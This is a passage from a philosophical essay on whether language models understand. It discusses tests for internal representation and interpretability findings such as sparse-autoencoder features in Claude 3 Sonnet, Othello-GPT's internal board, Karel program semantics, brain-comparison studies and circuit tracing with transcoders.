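A sceptic can answer that the model is a fuzzier kind of table, which sorts new inputs by their resemblance to old ones. Yetman describes an English–French translator that files words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" is not in its files, but it translates the word as *chaton* because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a table is no alternative to representation, because its files already represent features of the input. This is fair, but "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the translator could easily translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too. It represents spelling and generalises from it without understanding anything about cats.

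### Four tests for a representation

A representation is an internal state that stands for something. Philosophers who write about language models mostly choose from four tests for one, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Someone can read the information out of the model's activations.
2. Those activations help to cause the output.
3. The model exploits the information, and this explains why it succeeds.
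4. The activations can be wrong about what they stand for.

Yetman makes the idea of carrying information precise with a standard measure, mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is the internal state, z is the thing it may stand for, and H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a value. Suppose a door in a story is open half the time and closed half the time. The activations carry one bit of information about the door if they always determine which it is, and none if they are unrelated to it. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if carrying information were enough for representation, there would be no special barrier to language models representing the world.

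Carrying information is surely not enough for understanding, since smoke carries information about fire. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that information forms in a model's activations from the claim that later computation uses it. A successful probe alone supports only the first claim.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which can guide you across the city or soak up spilled milk. Only navigation uses what the map shows about the streets. Likewise, if researchers change an activation from "door open" to "door closed", the characters in the story should stop walking through the door. If the model produces gibberish instead, the researchers have shown only that the change disrupts the model.

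Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why it matters whether a system exploits a correspondence. Williams thinks that mirroring alone is not enough to show representation, because almost any structure mirrors many others. Yet researchers often conclude that a model's activations represent real things because relations among the activations mirror relations among those things. In rats, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong connections with one another. These cells are a plausible map because a rat's brain may use the connections to work out the shortest route to a goal.

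A model's internal structure can also correspond to one thing only because it corresponds to another. The geometry of colour that language models recover from text may be an example. If people use the names of similar colours in similar sentences, a map of how they use colour words will also look like a map of colours. To tell which of the two a model represents, we have to know which correspondence explains its success. For a model whose only task is to continue text, it isn't obvious that a correspondence with real colours ever explains its success. Williams considers this a serious challenge, but thinks models trained only on text may still be able to meet it.

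Yetman argues that representation doesn't require success. A good map is still a map even if someone reliably gets lost with it because they hold the compass the wrong way round. Yetman therefore requires only that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. This seems right for representation, but understanding requires more, since a person who reliably gets lost with a good map doesn't understand how to read it.

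The last test is the most disputed. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a representation could in principle misrepresent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière trace this possibility to the functions that training gives to internal states. Yetman drops the requirement, partly because accuracy alone explains little. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly will still serve a driver who stays on the highways. But the test matters because researchers need a way to tell a model's mistake from a wrong label. If an activation labelled "closed door" also appears when the door is open, either could be the explanation. Without an independent account of what the activation is supposed to track, researchers can explain away any error by changing the label.

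Passing all four tests is not enough for understanding. The metal strip in an old thermostat passes them: it bends with the temperature, switches the heating on and off, keeps the room comfortable *because* it tracks the temperature, and gives a wrong reading when someone puts a lamp beside it. Yet nobody thinks the strip understands heat. Yetman therefore leaves open whether a model's representations amount to understanding.

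### Concepts, facts and principles

On a long-standing philosophical view, understanding requires connections, which the thermostat lacks. It has one state that tracks one quantity. Someone who understands heat can relate it to fire, ice, fever and the price of gas. Beckmann and Queloz start from this idea and distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

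Conceptual understanding means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. A model does this with a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have also found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features in ways that match the facts, as when a feature for Michael Jordan activates one for basketball. Some of these connections stay fixed after training, while others depend on a changing situation, such as the position in a board game. Principled understanding means having a circuit that works out facts instead of a collection of them.

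Many models contain a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that if "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a text, the model favours "Jordan" after the next "Michael". The circuit is a general procedure that works even on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it connects no facts.

Their main example shows the difference between memorising and using a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from zero after 112. So 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The network had first memorised answers and then learned a rule,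 which was to treat each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles, so that passing a full turn started the count again from zero.

A probe should be able to read the answer 13 from both the rule-user and the memoriser just before the output, and changing that activation should change either one's answer, so neither test tells them apart. A more informative test is to intervene earlier, swapping the internal representation of 55 for that of 56. The rule-user should then add one to its answer, whatever the other number is. The memoriser can do this only if it has stored the new sum. A memoriser that had stored all 12,769 sums would always pass this test. It would be Block's machine for arithmetic, and only an examination of how it got from the two numbers to the answer could distinguish it from the rule-user.

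Nanda and colleagues examined the network this way at various points in training. They switched off the parts that added angles, to see how the network did from memory, and then switched off everything else, to see how those parts did alone. The rule developed before the network's accuracy on new sums rose sharply, so for a while the network contained a good rule but still failed the test. Accuracy rose when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

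### Sound circuitry

The three tiers describe what a model contains, and a model can contain a good rule without using it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose a definition that allows for this. Their central term, "sound circuitry", means a set of features, connections and circuits that would give reliable answers to a certain type of task if the model used it properly. The answers must be reliable because the circuitry's states mirror the parts of the subject that matter to the task and how those parts depend on one another. Soundness comes in degrees, and the mirroring can be approximate but not accidental. Researchers also need independent grounds for their interpretation of what the states stand for.

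They say a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly recruits sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. A model with a sound procedure for addition could fail this test in three ways on a word problem about 55 apples and 71 pears. The wording might not activate the procedure. The procedure might be activated but receive 17 instead of 71 from another part of the model. Or it might correctly produce 126, but a competing mechanism that favours round numbers might push the output to 130. Each time, the model would contain sound circuitry but would not understand what it was doing. From the outside, it would look the same as a model with no procedure for addition.

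Any broader claim that a model understands a subject must specify the task, the range of cases, and the conditions of use, such as whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. The task matters because a model may be able to carry out a procedure but not explain it, or vice versa.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, while hold is how reliably the model uses that circuitry correctly and the circuitry determines the output. Shallow understanding or a weak hold alone will make a model perform inconsistently, but the remedies differ. A model whose circuitry is missing or unsound needs further basic training, whereas lighter training afterwards may be enough if the circuitry is only dormant or outweighed.

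### Can plain statistical language do the same job?

Many critics would accept all these findings and still object to the word "understanding". They say that a language model multiplies matrices and matches patterns, and that calling some of this "understanding" only misleads people. Queloz and Beckmann answer with what they call the reintroduction argument. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust the unusual diagnosis it suggests. Knowing that the model multiplied matrices doesn't help her, since it would have done so for a ludicrous diagnosis too. Calling the process pattern matching doesn't help either, unless she can separate the patterns that follow the causes of the disease from those that follow the wording of her question.

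The doctor might instead look at the model's record, but a model can score 95% on a medical benchmark while relying on many shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann cite a case in which GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews reliably but relied partly on actors' names, and swapping in a different name often reversed its classification. The doctor could ask how the model has done on cases like hers, but which cases are relevantly similar depends on the disease, which she is still trying to identify. So she needs to know how the model produced its answer. She might ask whether the answer would change if the causes changed, whether it would stay the same under irrelevant changes, whether it fits the model's other answers, or whether it comes from a general rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these criteria as an account of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who can tell trustworthy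 outputs from untrustworthy ones has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

The first half of this argument is convincing. "Statistics" and "matrix multiplication" describe the good and the bad cases equally well, so neither term can explain the difference. It is less clear that the missing distinction has to be understanding. Doctors trust blood tests because of their known error rates, not because they think the tests understand blood. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that a blood test does one fixed job, whereas people consult a language model about cases unlike any on record. A pocket calculator is a harder case for them. It handles sums that nobody has tried, using a procedure that mirrors the structure of arithmetic. We trust it more than we trust most people, but few of us would say that it understands addition.

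A critic can therefore accept the distinction between sound and unsound mechanisms but still refuse to call the sound ones understanding. Queloz and Beckmann partly answer this objection, since they want to revise the ordinary concept and drop the parts that don't suit machines. For instance, people who can do something can usually explain it, but Queloz and Beckmann don't expect this of models. Their argument does show that a list of a model's mathematical operations leaves out a difference that matters in practice.

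### Reasons to withhold the word

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) recommends caution with words like "knows", "believes" and "understanding". Suppose Alice asks what country lies south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and a chatbot tell her it is Burundi. Bob understands that Alice asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it in a book or argue about it. The model inside the chatbot produces a likely continuation of some text. Shanahan says that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also predict that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though that prediction involves no knowledge of a fact about the world.

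Shanahan separates the bare language model from the larger system around it, and allows that a system with enough ways to check its words against the world might have beliefs. But he holds that the bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth. His argument doesn't support a claim this strong. Most of what people write about the location of Burundi is true, so an internal state that tracked the truth might well help a model predict what they write. Whether any model has such a state is a question for experiments. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions that it would have to meet: it should be accurate, its verdicts should be consistent with one another, it should work uniformly, and the model should use it.

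The philosopher Lisa Titus is more sceptical in "Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?" (2024). Yetman counts her among those who hold that no amount of success would show that language models are genuine thinkers, because of *how* they achieve it. On this reading, she agrees with Block that a system's internal workings matter. If her objection is that models work only from the statistics of word patterns, its strength depends partly on what researchers find inside them. It would be weaker against the network that learned to add angles than against the same network when it was still memorising.

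Others will feel that all these tests leave out conscious experience, which they consider part of understanding. Searle's Chinese room may appeal to people largely for this reason, since they can easily imagine being the man inside and having no sense of what the characters mean. The philosopher Galen Strawson compares a French speaker and someone who knows no French as they listen to the same news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only the French speaker's includes understanding.

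Understanding may not require conscious experience. A French speaker who is asleep still understands French, and much of the processing involved in listening to a sentence, such as working out its grammar, happens outside awareness. Yetman notes that the standard examples of representation in cognitive science are unconscious. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that we credit the sleeper with understanding only because she could wake up and have the experience, and that the unconscious processes merely serve a conscious mind.

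If that is right, passing every test above would show only that a model is competent. To show that it understands, researchers would also need to know which mechanisms produce experience, and there is no generally accepted theory of that. The tests would still be useful in practice, since the doctor would want to know whether the model based its diagnosis on the causes of the disease or on how she phrased her question.

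## Do models represent the things and situations that text describes?

To understand a story, a language model would need some internal record of the people, places and objects in it, and of their state at each point, such as who is in the kitchen and whether the door is locked. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, records of the things themselves would give the model conceptual understanding, and records of their changing state would give it state-of-the-world understanding. No developer builds such records in, so "disclosed" here means discovered by researchers. Anyone can download several of the models studied and check the findings, but the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, the subject of the most famous finding, are not public.

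### Probes

The simplest way to look for a record is to train a probe. Researchers run a model on many texts for which they already know the answer to some question, such as whether the door in the story is open, and save the activations. They train a small classifier to answer the question from the activations alone, then test it on texts it has not seen. A linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

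where x is the list of activations at one position and W is a table of learned weights with one row per possible answer. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has a small extra layer, which lets it detect combinations that no weighted sum can.

Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers tested networks for grammatical categories, sentence length and much else, and compiled a long list of information that activations contain. But a powerful probe may work out the answer by itself. Activations carry traces of the words a model has read, and the probe could use those to infer whether the door is open, as a human reader would. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success isn't due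 to the model's training.

### More features than neurons

A probe can detect only what researchers choose to test for. To learn what a model represents without guessing in advance, researchers try to break its activations into meaningful pieces. Neurons, the individual units in a multilayer perceptron, don't work well as these pieces because a typical neuron activates in several unrelated contexts.

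Two hypotheses may explain this. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a feature, which is a direction given by a particular set of proportions among all the numbers in its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features than it has numbers to store them in. GPT-2 Small's residual stream, for example, has 768 numbers at each position, so at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another. But in a space that large, two directions picked at random are usually within a few degrees of a right angle, so a model can fit in many more directions that barely interfere with one another.

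Some interference remains. If the directions for lithium and the Golden Gate Bridge are not quite perpendicular, a text about lithium will produce a weak false signal for the bridge. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, which is usually the case because most texts are about very few of the things a model has learned about.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, researchers have to find the directions without knowing what they are or how many there are. Since about 2023, the most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the language model's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. This was the first time the method had worked on a large commercial model.

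The autoencoder tries to rebuild each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature number i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder calculates the strength as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts b and all the ds, es and cs to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

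L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight (Templeton and colleagues used 5). Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct everything from thousands of meaningless directions at once. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

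The autoencoder produces numbered directions, and these formulas contain no term for bridges or any other concept. People or other language models label each direction afterwards from the texts that activate it most.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude's residual stream, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. This left the largest with only about 12 million live features.

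Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. When Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fit each of about a thousand pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The ratings were consistently high where the feature was strongly active, but text that activated it weakly was often about something related, such as another bridge or a San Francisco landmark.

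In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic on the forum LessWrong argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues concede that features become less specific at low strengths. They offer several explanations, including interference between directions and flaws in the autoencoder, and argue that the strongest activations affect the output most. Both sides can be right, since the feature is good evidence that the text mentions the bridge only when it is strongly active.

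The opposite question, whether the feature activates *whenever* the bridge comes up, is harder to answer, and Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check. They gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text. These results show that the feature detects more than the English words "Golden Gate".

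Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the feature affects what Claude writes by steering, which means forcing a feature to a chosen strength while the model runs. This in effect adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge, though it would otherwise have replied that it was an AI with no physical form. They had labeled the feature by looking at texts about the bridge, and the label correctly predicted the effect in a conversation unrelated to bridges.

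Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical objection. Any network that gets good at predicting text will compress it, and compression produces internal variables that correlate with things in the world, so finding a correlate of the bridge does not show that the model has anything *about* the bridge. They reply that the feature also drives the output, which a mere correlate would not do. This partly answers the objection, but the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside anything Claude would encounter in use, and a direction that only made bridge-related words more likely could have much the same effect. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that the steered model's mistake recalls a traditional requirement for having a concept, that one can apply it incorrectly. This seems generous, since Anthropic caused the mistake.

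It is also unclear how much the boundaries between concepts come from the model rather than the autoencoder. The smallest dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tended to have their own features only in larger dictionaries. The same activations can therefore yield a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or one for famous sights, depending on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

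### Bugs and sums

Two less famous features from the same work are better evidence of understanding, because steering them gave sensible answers to a different question. One responds to errors in code. It activated when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in each of three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English walking directions. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling.

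When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, Claude invented an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on the program with the misspelling, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, Claude also rewrote the code correctly, although Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depended on the exact wording.

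The other feature responds to functions that add. In one test, a function called "bar" did no arithmetic itself but called another function, "foo". The feature activated on "bar" when "foo" added its inputs, but not in a matching version where the called function multiplied them. The researchers then gave Claude a function that multiplied 1 by 2, with the addition feature forced on. Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

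An increase in the likelihood of words like "plus" would not explain an answer of 3. The intervention replaced one operation with another, and the rest of the model's computation proceeded as if the code contained the new operation. However, this evidence comes from only a few hand-picked cases. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture what the model computes, and methods like theirs can produce false positives.

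Researchers have continued to find features that respond to different forms of the same thing. The eye feature that responds to ":)" comes from 2025 work by Tarng and colleagues, and it also responds to the carets in the face "^_^". These features all represent kinds of things or properties, but a reader also has to keep track of a situation that changes from one sentence to the next.

### A board that no one described

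Testing whether a model tracks the situation in a novel is hard because people disagree about what the situation is. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colour of discs all over the board, and a single move can change many of them.

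Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "D6, C4". It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no board or rules, and no explicit information that C4 is next to C5. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

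Memorisation could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. So the nonlinear probes could not have been computing the board just from the parts of the move list that a random network preserves.

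Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by editing it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated this through the later layers so that the network could not restore the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had no effect.

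The most impressive test used boards that no legal game can reach, so no sequence of moves in the training data could lead to them. The model's predictions still matched the edited board, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is very hard to explain if the model is looking up similar games.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they were trained to classify squares by colour. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and finding a legal move only requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the best got 99.6% of squares right. A linear probe can't recover black and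 white from this representation because it computes a weighted sum, which cannot swap the labels on every other move.

This made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream, which left an average of 0.10 errors. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02. Without an edit, the average was about 2.7 in both cases.

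They also found how the model represents which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy the names of played squares to later positions in the move sequence, and the "empty" direction is close to the opposite of what the heads write there. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, up from 76.8% just before.

Othello-GPT seems to rely only partly on its internal board to choose moves. If it always worked out the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also has a simpler method that does not need the whole board. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the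 predictions as expected, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

The model must take some shortcut from the list of moves to the board. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board once per move in sequence. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) even reports that a linear probe works on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

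### How far does Othello generalise?

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can form a model of what the tokens describe. It is weaker evidence about chatbots because Othello differs from ordinary text. In Othello, the moves played so far completely determine the board, and the legal next moves depend only on the board, so training strongly favors representing it. In ordinary text, the next word often has little to do with where the people described are standing.

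Li and colleagues' results are some evidence that this matters. They trained another copy on far fewer games, about 110,000, played by humans, who choose moves to win, so the board is only part of what determines the next token. This copy's top prediction was an illegal move 5% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got the board wrong on 9.4% of squares.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven models, including the open-weight language models Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on human language did not generally help, and sometimes it hurt. On the human games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6% when it started from scratch and 13.6% when it started from its English training.

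To get evidence that did not depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear transformation that would turn one trained model's activations into another's, without telling the algorithm which activations came from the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy and conclude, contrary to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, that models trained on text alone can solve the symbol grounding problem. Models that agree this closely have surely learned the same structure, but their agreement does not show that the structure is grounded, since two people who had memorized the same Chinese dictionary would also agree.

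Their models did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. The error rate rose from under 0.1% to between 3% and 6% on the random games, and to between 22% and 37% on the human games. Two separate chances to make a mistake would not explain such a large increase. The models could read the current board well enough to pick a legal move, but they were much less reliable at working out what the board would look like afterwards. A model can also succeed at a task despite having an inaccurate map, as did one that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan.

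### A robot on a grid

Computer programs are closer to language than Othello moves are, because a program is a text whose meaning is what happens when a computer runs it. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million weights on programs for a robot called Karel, which moves around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. Karel's five commands are move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put down a marker.

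Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The examples didn't include the grids' intermediate states. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

The model seems to have learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. For the first half of training, it produced repetitive programs, about 10% of which were correct. The programs then became more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter of training, the variety hardly changed, while accuracy rose to over 90%.

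As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard tried to read from its activations where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether it would be looking at an obstacle. Linear probes scored 63% on a combined measure of the three, and probes with two extra layers scored 82%. The scores rose over the second half of training and closely tracked the share of correct programs.

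The gap between 63% and 82% raises the old objection that the activations might contain only the commands written so far, and that the larger probes might have learned to run them. To test this, Jin and Rinard made up alternative meanings for the commands and trained new probes to report where the robot would be under those meanings. If "turn left" and "turn right" traded places, for instance, someone with only a written record of the commands could follow the new rules as easily as the old ones. So if the probes were doing all the interpreting, the new ones should have scored about as well as the originals. They scored lower, which suggests that the model had already done some of the interpreting, using the commands' real meanings.

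Jin and Rinard also looked for signs that the activations contain the robot's future positions before the model has written the commands that lead there. The evidence for this is thin. For one step ahead, the best probe scored 79%, while assuming that the robot's current state will not change scores 84%. For two steps ahead, the probe scored 77% and the assumption 76%.

Their intervention changed the meanings that the probe had to learn but not the model's activations. This rules out an alternative explanation that could apply to any probing study. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, however, it cannot show that the model uses its record of the robot to choose the next command.

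Both of these worlds are boards with only 64 squares. The early evidence was weaker for stories in English. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that two language models at least weakly encoded the state of simple scenes described in text.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different situations. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that many critics who say language models don't understand language have in mind abilities that, in people, are separate from language. Working out who did what to whom, by contrast, is almost purely a matter of understanding language.

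Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, compared models with human brains on this point. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. The sentences came in six sets of 18, each built by altering one original, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some alterations added details or replaced a word. Others kept the main words but swapped their roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

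Brain scans and activations are very different, so Fodor and colleagues compared them indirectly. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two vectors were. They then checked whether pairs with similar brain activity also had similar vectors. The table gives the correlations for pairs from the same set, using brain activity from the regions that process language. It also gives the correlations with ratings by about 500 other people of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

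| Way of representing a sentence | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Diagram of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked directly for a rating | not applicable | 0.838 |

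The transformers did better than a method that ignores word order, but they still treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The methods that explicitly mark who did what matched brain activity more closely. All the correlations were small, partly because scans are noisy, but the difference between the transformers and the best method was highly significant. *eLife*'s editors called the evidence in an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), "solid" but noted that the sentences were tightly controlled.

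Fodor and colleagues claim only that transformers do not combine information about who did what to whom into an overall representation of the sentence in the way the brain does. They expressly deny that their results show that models don't track this information at all, although a hasty reader could take that from the headline on the news site PsyPost, *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* (Dolan, 2026). GPT-4's ratings matched people's better than any other method did, and the "separate vectors for each role" in the table relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

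Even that claim depends on how one measures a model's overall representation. For several of the models, including Llama 3, Fodor and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. In a simplified case where a model represents each person by adding a direction for the role to a direction for the word, the first sentence would contain "cameraman + bringer" and "director + receiver". If the two men traded places, it would contain "director + bringer" and "cameraman + receiver". The two sums are identical, so the average would not show who had which role, even if the model had marked the roles perfectly at every token. Real activations are messier, but averaging is still a poor way to look for roles.

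A second result is a reason for caution about treating a match with brain activity as a test of understanding. People's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with brain activity, which puts them between the transformers and the methods that mark roles, but this is no reason to think the raters failed to understand the sentences. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

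The models were also far from the best available when the study came out. Most of the five transformers in the average were built specifically to turn sentences into vectors, and the Llama 3 model was the small version with 8 billion weights. GPT-4 is closed, so Fodor and colleagues could study its ratings but not its activations.

The study does weaken a popular argument on the other side. Language models' activations predict brain activity fairly well when people listen to stories, and some researchers infer that models and brains process language in similar ways. But *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of this success to the meanings of individual words and little of it to sentence structure. Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that a space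 with only 1–3% as many dimensions as a model's activations predicts brain activity as well as the full activations do. The directions in that space also differ from those along which the activations vary most. A model can therefore resemble the brain in a small part of its activations and differ from it in the rest, so whether a study reports similarity or difference will depend on its method.

Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that a resemblance between a model's representations and the brain's can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot identify one, because different procedures can produce similar representations. A lack of resemblance is also inconclusive, since Block's Martians would presumably do badly in Fodor and colleagues' comparison too, and Block would still call them intelligent.

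## By what internal steps do models arrive at their answers?

A model that keeps a record of a situation still has to use that record to reach an answer. The steps it takes matter because, as Block's machine showed, a right answer can come from a stored list as well as from reasoning. When a model recalls an answer, its weights already contain the link between question and answer. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows the options without settling on one. A general procedure works out the answer for a whole class of cases, including ones that weren't in the training data. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, linked facts would give a model state-of-the-world understanding, and a general procedure that ties facts together would give it principled understanding. "Disclosed" again means discovered by researchers. Some of the best-known discoveries concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights only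 Anthropic has.

### Swapping in a readable network

Sparse autoencoders show which features are active at one point in a model, but not how one feature leads to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for following these connections. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to do the work of the model's multilayer perceptrons with units that are easier to read. At each layer ℓ it computes

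a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_kℓ a_k, summed over every layer k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ gives the strength of each feature, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the original multilayer perceptron. E_ℓ and D_kℓ are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and heavy use of features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

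The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of all its multilayer perceptrons, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, on a test set that left out easy tokens. To study a particular prompt, they therefore copy the original model's attention weights and add back what the features miss at each layer as "error nodes". The patched network then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

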